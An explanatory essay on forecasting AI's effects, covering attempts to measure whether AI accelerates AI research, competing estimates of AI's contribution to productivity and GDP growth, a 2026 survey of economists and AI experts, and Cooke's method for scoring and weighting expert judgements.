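To measure whether AI systems themselves are improving faster, which none of these figures does, Anthropic uses a capability index based on one by Epoch AI. Anthropic's index combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one number per model, using a statistical method that puts benchmark difficulty and model ability on the same scale. Anthropic fits one straight line to the index scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If the index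 rose by 10 points a year before that date and 20 points a year after it, the ratio is 2.

When Anthropic included Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign, but only if AI causes it. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. These interviews are Anthropic's most direct evidence, but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details are confidential. Few benchmarks were difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

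Anthropic added that any help from AI would have come from earlier models, so it would not show what Mythos Preview could do. Redwood replied that if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

A steady index is also inconclusive. If new advances are getting harder to find, the index could stay steady even while AI helps a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers this possibility in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, but doubts that it explains the whole trend.

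The index may also fail to measure the abilities that matter most for research. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased system called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month's progress. But it correctly diagnosed 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from Anthropic's past work, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

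In that August assessment, Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

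### Models based on past progress

The formula with L and C gives the speed-up at one moment. To forecast several years ahead, modellers also have to estimate how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Tom Davidson, one of the interviewers in the five-person study, and the AI Futures Project have both built models for this. A simplified model of this kind is:

growth rate of software efficiency = k × R / S^β

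S is software efficiency, or how much AI performance a company gets from a given amount of computing power. R is research input, k is a constant, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder.

Past data can provide an estimate of β. In an invented example, software efficiency (S) doubles seven times at a steady rate while research input (R) doubles five times. Growth in the model is steady only if R and S^β rise by the same factor, so β must be 5/7, or about 0.71.

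If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, R rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 0.71), or 1.22. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes just under 10, and five doublings take 42 months instead of 60.

That calculation assumes that researchers are the only input. If research also needs computing power, which is in fixed supply, and labour has a weight of 0.55, each doubling of software efficiency raises R by a factor of only 2^0.55. That is too little to offset the growing difficulty, so progress slows and the five doublings take 76 months. The same past data are therefore consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown. In this example, progress accelerates only if the weight on labour exceeds 0.71.

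The relative weight of labour and computing power is hard to estimate from past data, because AI companies have generally added researchers and computers at the same time. The form of the equation is also uncertain. The table compares two formulas that weight labour and computing power equally, with computing power held constant.

| Labour | Research pace: √(L × C) | Research pace: 2 / (1/L + 1/C) |
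|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 900 | 30 | 2.0 |

In the first formula, extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computers, while in the second, research can never go more than twice as fast without more computing power. The formulas give the same result if labour and computing power grow by the same factor, so a record of balanced growth is no help in telling which one is right. They differ little at the modest speed-ups companies report today, but at 900 times the labour they differ 15-fold, which is wider than the tenfold range (2 to 20) from the interviews. Redwood leans toward the first kind of formula but is not sure.

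Modellers also have to choose a limit. In the accelerating example, each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about five and a half years. Progress must slow down before then, but past data contain no sign of when.

AI companies could estimate the weight on labour by randomly assigning some research teams more computing power and others more AI assistance, then comparing what the teams achieve. This would replace the most influential guess in these models with a measurement, although it would not show what happens with 900 times as much labour.

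## AI's effect on economic growth

Even very fast AI research adds little to economic growth until companies use the results. Economists mostly measure growth with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and total factor productivity (TFP), how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. TFP rises when people find better ways to use what they already have.

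A forecast can describe either the size of the economy or its growth rate. If a technology makes an economy 10% larger over ten years, it adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years. After that, growth returns to its old rate unless something else has changed.

### McKinsey's $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year

In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey estimated in *The economic potential of generative AI* that AI systems that produce text, images and code could add $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. McKinsey drew on more than 100 industry experts to list 63 uses across 16 business functions. It then estimated each use's value as a share of what companies spend on that function. About three-quarters of the total came from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research.

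| Function | Estimated gain as a share of spending on it |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 30–45% |
| Software engineering | 20–45% |
| Research and development | 10–15% |
| Marketing | 5–15% |
| Sales | 3–5% |

If an industry spends $100 billion each on customer service and sales, these percentages imply gains of $30 to $45 billion in customer service and $3 to $5 billion in sales. The spending can be measured, but the percentages come from a mix of expert opinion and a few early studies. Even the low end of the software range is a clear gain, and METR's first trial with developers did not find one.

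The total is a potential gain, with no date given for reaching it. The world economy was worth about $100 trillion at the time, so this would be a one-time increase of about 2.6% to 4.4%.

To estimate when machines could take over work, McKinsey divided about 850 occupations into some 2,100 activities and listed which of 18 abilities, such as understanding language or fine motor skills, each activity requires. It used experts' judgements to estimate when machines would match people at each ability. An activity can be automated only when machines have every ability it requires, so if those abilities are expected in 2024, 2027 and 2040, the estimated date for the activity is 2040.

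After allowing time for businesses to develop and adopt the systems, McKinsey concluded that half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, about a decade earlier than it had previously estimated. Its earliest date for human-level understanding of language moved from 2027 to 2023, the year of the report. From these estimates, McKinsey derived a gain in labour productivity (output per hour worked) of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year until 2040. This figure is easier to compare with other forecasts than a total in trillions of dollars.

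Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had used a similar approach in 2013, when they estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then extended those labels to 702 occupations, using official descriptions of the skills each one needs. The 47% refers to jobs that computers might be able to do, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not predict how many people would lose their jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still describes their work as the standard baseline for classifying occupations by exposure to automation.

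### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, tried to tie the forecast to published measurements. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

If 5% of what an economy does becomes 20% cheaper, the same output costs 1% less, and people can use the freed resources to produce something else. This is the general savings calculation again, which multiplies an adoption share by an impact percentage. Acemoglu used the following inputs, first circulated in 2024.

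| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings of tasks by people and a language model |
| Part of this worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Work affected | 4.6% | 19.9% × 23% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of two experiments |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | Labour is a little over half of costs |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

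The gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the ten-year gain at 0.71%.

Acemoglu considers a TFP gain of 0.66% too high, because the two experiments studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Other work is harder to learn because success depends on the context and can't be judged objectively. Acemoglu classed about a quarter of the affected work as hard and assumed that AI would save only a quarter as much on it, which lowers the gain to about 0.53%. According to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu still expected a gain of roughly 0.55% in June 2026, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. GDP rises by more than TFP because companies invest more when investment becomes more productive.

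### Who decided which work is exposed

The first input comes from opinions, though it looks like a measurement. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, asked people and a language model to judge each task listed in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. It goes into a second category if the model could save that much time only with extra software that someone could build.

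Analysts have to decide how much to count tasks that AI could help with only if extra software were added. One common approach counts each as half a task. In a hypothetical occupation with 20 tasks, of which 3 are directly exposed and 6 would need extra software, exposure is 15% if those 6 tasks are excluded, 30% if they count at half and 45% if they count in full.

Raters also had to imagine how well software would work before anyone had built it. The threshold, a saving of half, may have been hard to judge even for existing software, since the two experiments Acemoglu used found an average saving of 27%. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between the economists' answers and the exposure ratings, so economists do not seem to rely on such ratings.

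The 23% has a different weakness, because it comes from a study of whether companies would save money by automating visual tasks, such as inspecting products, with computer vision. Computer vision systems often have to be built and trained for a particular workplace, while a company that wants help with writing can subscribe to a chatbot. The share worth automating could well be higher for language models, but it could also be lower if mistakes are expensive to find.

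Moderate changes to the inputs make a large difference to the result.

| Inputs | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| 40% of work exposed instead of 19.9% | 1.3% |
| 50% of exposed work worth automating instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| Labour costs fall by 50% instead of 27% | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 5.3% |

The last row is about 0.5 percentage points a year, the bottom of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's range, which Karger and colleagues give as 0.5 to 1.3 points. Aghion and Bunel started from the same task ratings as Acemoglu but made different assumptions about adoption and about how much work is worth automating. Their estimates are 7 to 19 times his.

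Economists at the OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points with a model that treats each sector separately. They point out that sectors where AI does little could hold back the total, because as AI makes some services cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on others, such as personal care, where productivity grows slowly.

### Early tools and new tasks

Both experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% cost saving used tools that are now several generations old. In one, people with access to an early version of ChatGPT finished short writing tasks about 40% faster. In the other, customer service agents using a system built on GPT-3 resolved 14% more problems an hour. Acemoglu uses these results in a ten-year forecast in which the cost saving does not grow as AI improves.

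*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects most strongly to what Acemoglu left out. It calls the formula "super simple" and says the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important ones. Two likely examples are tasks that nobody does today and faster scientific research. Hulten's theorem adds up savings on existing work, so it cannot count products that do not exist yet.

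Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter, and told Lichtenberg that they are the "real pathway" to AI that complements people. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he says research by economist David Autor and co-authors shows that new tasks account for much of US wage growth after the Second World War. He says that 40% to 50% of the work people do in the United States now is related to such tasks. But he does not think new tasks appear automatically. When Japanese and South Korean carmakers introduced robots, they redesigned jobs and created many new tasks, while American companies did not.

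This is a fair reason not to add a fixed bonus for new tasks, but it leaves the forecast incomplete. If new tasks were that important in the past, the effect it omits could easily be larger than 0.66%. However, most of those tasks accumulated over decades, so the contribution of new tasks within ten years may be modest.

Acemoglu argues that automation pays only if machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of installing them can cancel out small improvements. For really large gains, he says, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). He doubts that this will come soon. In August he told Fortune (2026) that AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Employment in customer service has barely changed, although McKinsey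 expected some of the largest savings there.

Acemoglu's low forecast depends partly on a forecast of AI's abilities, and recent predictions of those abilities have mostly been too cautious. If AI becomes able to do most jobs within ten years, his argument no longer supports a gain below 1%. The evidence from companies supports his forecast better, because it shows that adoption can lag far behind what AI can do.

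### Estimates from recorded use of Claude

In late 2025 Anthropic estimated that broad adoption of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. It used data that McKinsey and Acemoglu lacked, the conversations people have with its AI system, Claude. Anthropic had Claude read anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. It then combined the time savings with each kind of task's share of the economy's work, using the same theorem as Acemoglu.

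That estimate assumed that the tasks succeeded. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes Anthropic's next analysis, published in January 2026, in which Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded. The analysis covered a million Claude app conversations and a million API records from November 2025. Companies use the API to build Claude into their own software.

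| Estimate | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 |
| Also allowing for bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 |

A bottleneck here is a part of a job that is essential but that AI can't speed up. Allowing for both problems cut the original gain by more than half.

AI failures greatly reduce the time saved because the user still has to do the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, a saving of 80%. If AI fails 40% of the time, and the user then does the whole task by hand, the average time is 12 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 minutes, and the saving falls to 40%. The saving is even smaller if the user notices the failure late or not at all.

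Claude succeeded through the API on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of tasks that would take more than five hours. Its success rate fell to 50% for tasks of around 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimates that the rate in the app would fall to 50% at around 19 hours, probably because users can correct Claude as they go. Users may also bring it only the long tasks they expect to succeed. If so, the lower success rates on long tasks in the API would understate the problem in ordinary work, where tasks aren't chosen to suit the AI.

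These figures describe how people use AI in practice, but the percentages are also judgements, made by a language model. Claude's estimates of how long a person would have taken are guesses, and they don't account for what happened after the conversation ended, when a user may have discarded the answer or spent an hour fixing it. The company that sells Claude also has an interest in the result, although it published a correction that made its product look less valuable.

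Claude use is concentrated in certain tasks. The ten most common tasks make up 24% of conversations in the app. Coding and mathematics make up 34% of conversations in the app and 46% in the API. This fits Acemoglu's view that AI has spread widely only in coding. To generalize from these users to the whole economy, Anthropic has to assume that other workers would save as much time as the people who already chose to use Claude.

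Anthropic expects later models to fail less often. If failures disappeared but bottlenecks remained, the gain would rise only part of the way back to 1.8 points.

### The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked several groups for forecasts of the US economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

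Respondents first gave their overall forecasts. They then forecast the same quantities for three versions of AI progress by 2030.

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
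- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

In every scenario, an ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people can. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly companies would adopt it. On average, economists gave a probability of 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one.

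The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the most recent five years, so most people expected AI to change it very little. Government agencies and private forecasters were even more cautious. Eight of nine other forecasts for 2025–2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

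Growth near 4% in the rapid scenario is high by recent standards, but the United States averaged about that from 1951 to 1973. At the economists' rates, GDP would double in 20 years in the rapid scenario and in 28 years in their overall forecast. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI.

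The economists expected machines that outperform people at most things to add only one percentage point to growth, mainly because new technology takes time to adopt. Factories and offices needed decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Economists expected annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to be about one percentage point higher by the late 2040s in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. If that difference lasted 20 years, TFP would end up 22% higher, a gain more than 30 times what Acemoglu estimated for ten years. Under his formula, which is accurate only for small changes, a gain that large would take a cost saving of roughly 44% on half of all work.

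Fewer than one in thirty of the invited experts ended up in the final sample, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, but this had little effect on the results. The prizes went to the best written explanations because it will be years before anyone knows which forecasts were accurate.

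Anchoring is a more serious concern. The survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. All four groups' overall growth forecasts for 2025–2029 fall within 0.1 percentage points of the historical average or of one another. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would respondents' knowledge that growth rates rarely change much.

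### What the respondents disagree about

Forecasters may disagree about economic growth because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about how AI will develop. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

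| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about AI's effects. The pattern was the same for employment, household income and inequality, and in the forecasts for 2050.

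A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If that scenario adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. The economists also disagreed about how fast the economy would grow in the rapid scenario. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

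The result would differ for people who expect explosive growth. If someone thinks that rapid progress would add 20 percentage points to growth, the same change in probability would change their growth forecast by 2.7 points. Some theoretical models allow such growth if AI automates both production and research. Karger and colleagues cut off the fitted distributions at 10% growth, and a few AI experts had forecast growth well above that. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the dispute between AI companies and economists, even if the finding holds among economists.

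The scenarios are also vague, which makes the two kinds of disagreement hard to separate. In the rapid scenario, one economist may picture AI that only just passes the threshold, while another pictures AI far beyond it. Their growth forecasts would differ because they pictured different AI, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues think this had only a small influence, since most written explanations described similar AI.

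Forecasts made by the LEAP panel in February 2026 also support this conclusion. Panel members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than this survey's respondents had, but made about the same forecasts for the economy. To improve growth estimates, forecasters should therefore spend less time asking experts when capable AI will arrive and more time measuring what happens in companies that already use AI.

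### Growth and adoption so far

The estimates use different measures, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Labour productivity usually rises by more than total factor productivity (TFP), because extra investment in equipment also raises output per worker.

| Estimate | Measure | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.05–0.07 |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.5–1.3 |
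| McKinsey | Labour productivity | 0.1–0.6 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | Labour productivity | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, after failures and bottlenecks | Labour productivity | 0.6–0.8 |

American TFP grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025. Generative AI was in wide use for only about half of that time, so the average is weak evidence of its effect. A contribution of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to detect, because TFP growth varies by much more than that from year to year. The highest estimates are easier to test. If AI were adding 1.3 points a year, TFP growth would more than double, and we could detect that in a few years of data.

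Employment data are also ambiguous. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to others after generative AI spread. Danish researchers found a similar decline, but it was no larger in companies that had adopted AI. Other work found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of work within ten years, but by Todd's count, people were already using it for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%, as Acemoglu assumes, total factor productivity would already be about 0.8% higher (5.7% × 14.4%), which is more than he forecast for the whole decade.

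The comparison is somewhat unfair to Acemoglu, because someone who asks a chatbot one question during a task has used AI but has not automated anything, and may have saved no time. A gain of 0.8% spread over three years would also be too small to detect in the TFP data. But the comparison still makes Acemoglu's adoption share look low, so a small saving per task is the main remaining factor that could keep the total gain small.

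The economists in the 2026 survey seem to have underestimated adoption as well. Their median forecast was that AI would assist with 10.1% of work hours in 2030, up from about 3.4% in 2024. If Todd's 5.7% measures roughly the same thing, use would pass 10% around 2028 even if growth doesn't speed up. AI also looks to be spreading within the United States faster than technologies did in the economists' historical examples. Anthropic estimates that use of Claude per person could become equal across states within two to five years, about ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the 20th century.

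The median economist's forecast that AI would use 4% of US electricity in 2030 also looks low. Berkeley Lab's main projection implies about 6.5% before counting cooling, not far below the 7.4% that economists expected in the rapid scenario.

Economists could be wrong about both companies' chip purchases and employees' chatbot use and still be right about growth, because both can go on for years before output per hour changes much. So far, AI has increased the amount of code companies write by more than the number of products they finish.

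## Testing experts on questions with known answers

The economists who forecast growth for 2045–2049 will not find out for two decades whether they were right. An analyst can learn sooner how well experts judge uncertainty by including interview questions whose answers the analyst already has or will soon get. The analyst then gives more weight in the forecast to experts who do well on these questions. This is the strongest case for using experts' numbers, because the weights are based on test results rather than reputation.

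An expert's reputation is a poor guide to their performance. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records, but not how well the experts performed.

### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a way to score and weight experts. Analysts have since used this five-step method, called the "classical model", in more than a hundred panels, on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanic eruptions.

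1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field, usually about ten.
2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a median, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score and an information score, which rewards narrow ranges.
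4. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
5. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions for the real questions, using these weights.

The calibration score is a probability. With 90% ranges, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more answers out of ten through bad luck, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The full score also checks whether the answers are split evenly around the medians. The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst calculates:

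deviation = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in interval i, and sᵢ is the actual share. The calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert's answers would deviate at least this much from the expected shares, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score uses a similar sum:

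information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the plausible scale that interval i covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole scale scores zero.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions whose answers are on a scale from 0 to 100. Both give medians of 50, but expert A's 90% range is typically 30 to 70, and expert B's is typically 45 to 55.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
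|---|---|---|
| Answers below the low value | 1 | 2 |
| Answers between low value and median | 4 | 2 |
| Answers between median and high value | 5 | 3 |
| Answers above the high value | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |

B's information score is about three times A's, but B's calibration score is nearly 50 times lower. In real panels, too, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

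If A thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology's cost will fall below some target and B thinks there is a 90% chance, the weighted forecast is 34%. With equal weights it would be 60%. If the analyst sets the cut-off at 0.05, B gets no weight and the forecast is A's 30%.

### How the experts scored

Colson and Cooke analysed 33 panels that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. The 320 experts were all established specialists, but only 87 had calibration scores above 0.05, a level that about 95% of well-calibrated experts would exceed. About a third scored below 0.0001. Around a fifth of the panels had no expert who scored above 0.05, and about two-thirds had at least two.

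In one panel, nine experts estimated how much invasive species brought by ships had cost fisheries and water users around the Great Lakes. These estimates cannot be checked directly, because nobody can observe what the lakes would be like if ocean-going ships had never reached them. The experts therefore also answered 13 test questions about related quantities for 2006, such as the weight of fish landed. Government agencies published the answers after the interviews.

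Calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about two billionths, and the expert with the lowest calibration score had the highest information score. Only two of the nine experts received any weight, one 65% and the other 35%. Their weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93. Weighting all nine equally gave a score of 0.04 and ranges that were 34% wider on average. Both methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, so weighting mainly changed how much uncertainty the panel reported.

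These scores overstate the method's performance, because the analysts set the weights and tested them on the same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier tests. It adds that those tests measured success by the product of calibration and information, which also determines the weights, and that this may have favoured Cooke's method.

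Cross-validation tests experts' weights on questions that were not used to set them. If a panel has ten test questions, researchers set the weights using eight, score the weighted combination on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 panels with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. Weighted combinations beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be less than one in five million.

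The weighted combinations scored higher overall because they were more informative. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43, slightly below the 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Weighting typically improved the product of calibration and informativeness by a factor of 1.6. The factor was about 2 when one expert received all the weight and 1.4 otherwise, so the method helps most when a panel includes a very good expert.

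Cross-validation doesn't answer the objection about the measure of success. When only two questions are used for checking, even a poorly calibrated forecaster can't score extremely badly, so narrow ranges may have an advantage they would not have in a longer test.

Cooke and colleagues also measured the distance between a single best estimate and the truth, which the weights are not designed to reduce. Averaging the experts' medians, as most analysts do, gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as combining the full distributions with equal weights. The paper describes the factor of 1.65 as a 65% reduction, but dividing an error by 1.65 reduces it by 39%. Combining the distributions with equal weights reduces it by 32%, so most of the benefit requires no test questions. Weighting may add even less than these figures suggest,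 because they were calculated from the same questions that set the weights.

Averaging experts' numbers can produce a forecast that none of them believes, so it helps to combine their probability distributions instead. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that is just as narrow and that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a range from about 0 to 11, which shows that they disagree. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while the true number was 200. The weighted and unweighted combinations of their distributions both had medians close to 200.

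### Luck and the choice of questions

Experts' scores might differ only because of luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, separately for each question. Shuffling removes any lasting differences between experts but keeps the luck. If only luck were involved, two or three of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

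This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of test questions, but weaker evidence that they will also be better on the real question. Analysts rarely find out whether they are, because they consult experts when they have no data. Analysts later obtained true answers to the real questions in only two of the 45 panels conducted up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that Colson and Cooke studied.

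Colson and Cooke reply that test questions should come from the same field as the real questions and closely resemble them. General knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Analysts can also ask about results in unpublished reports, so that experts have to forecast the answers.

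Testing experts on questions with known answers works well when the real question differs from the test questions only in subject, but less well when it is about a much later date. The Great Lakes experts also had to forecast fishing and water costs for 2025, and an expert who knows how much these vary from year to year may not know how they will change over two decades. A wind engineer in 2015 could have estimated the next year's costs accurately and still not foreseen the auctions that later drove costs down.

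Test questions can also be too similar to one another. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score if one unexpected event moves many of the answers in the same direction. For example, if all ten test questions are about the costs of energy equipment in the same year, a sudden rise in steel and shipping prices could cause an expert to miss most of the answers.

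The same paper notes older criticisms that the weights can change a lot depending on the choice of test questions and that the calibration score is not "proper". A proper score gives experts the best expected result only if they state what they believe. According to Colson and Cooke, the classical model has this property when there are many test questions, but most panels have about ten.

### The ice-sheet panel

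The method seems well suited to long-range forecasts of sea level, because past measurements may be a poor guide to how fast ice sheets will melt. In 2019 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and three others published forecasts of how much the ice sheets will add to future sea levels. They asked 20 experts and used 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best test questions took longer than writing them.

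Their later analysis found that the weights were unstable. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions for setting weights. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one of these versions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, so the choice of which three questions to leave out could determine whether an expert had all the weight or none.

Unstable weights could change the result greatly if the best-scoring experts disagreed, but would matter little if those experts gave similar forecasts. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method but not any particular set of weights.

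An earlier ice-sheet panel, run by Bamber and Willy Aspinall in 2013, was controversial. *A commentary on “How to interpret expert judgment assessments”* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) defended it by citing the method's record in dozens of panels on other subjects. That record is a reasonable argument for weighting experts instead of treating them equally. But it consists of answers that analysts could check soon after the interviews, so it can't show how accurate a forecast for the end of the century will be.

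### Adding people who understand adoption

Weighting experts doesn't help if they all lack the same knowledge. Engineers, for example, may not know enough about adoption to answer a question that depends on it. A hybrid elicitation method for technology forecasts therefore alternates between consulting technical specialists and people who know about adoption and public policy.

For example, engineers might estimate that a new battery will cost 30% to 50% less in 15 years. Policy specialists could then point out that a trade dispute might keep factories small, or that a subsidy might make them much larger. The engineers would reconsider their range, and the policy specialists could use the new costs to reconsider how many factories companies will build.

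In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who got no help. Wider ranges are an improvement only if they would otherwise be too narrow, as they usually were in the energy-cost elicitations. The briefings don't require test questions, so an analyst could combine them with Cooke's weights.

Mueller and colleagues used another hybrid, a rating method, for geothermal power. The analyst converts the experts' ratings into learning rates measured for other technologies, so the cost percentage comes from data, but someone still has to decide which technologies are comparable.

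### A risk estimate tied to a test score

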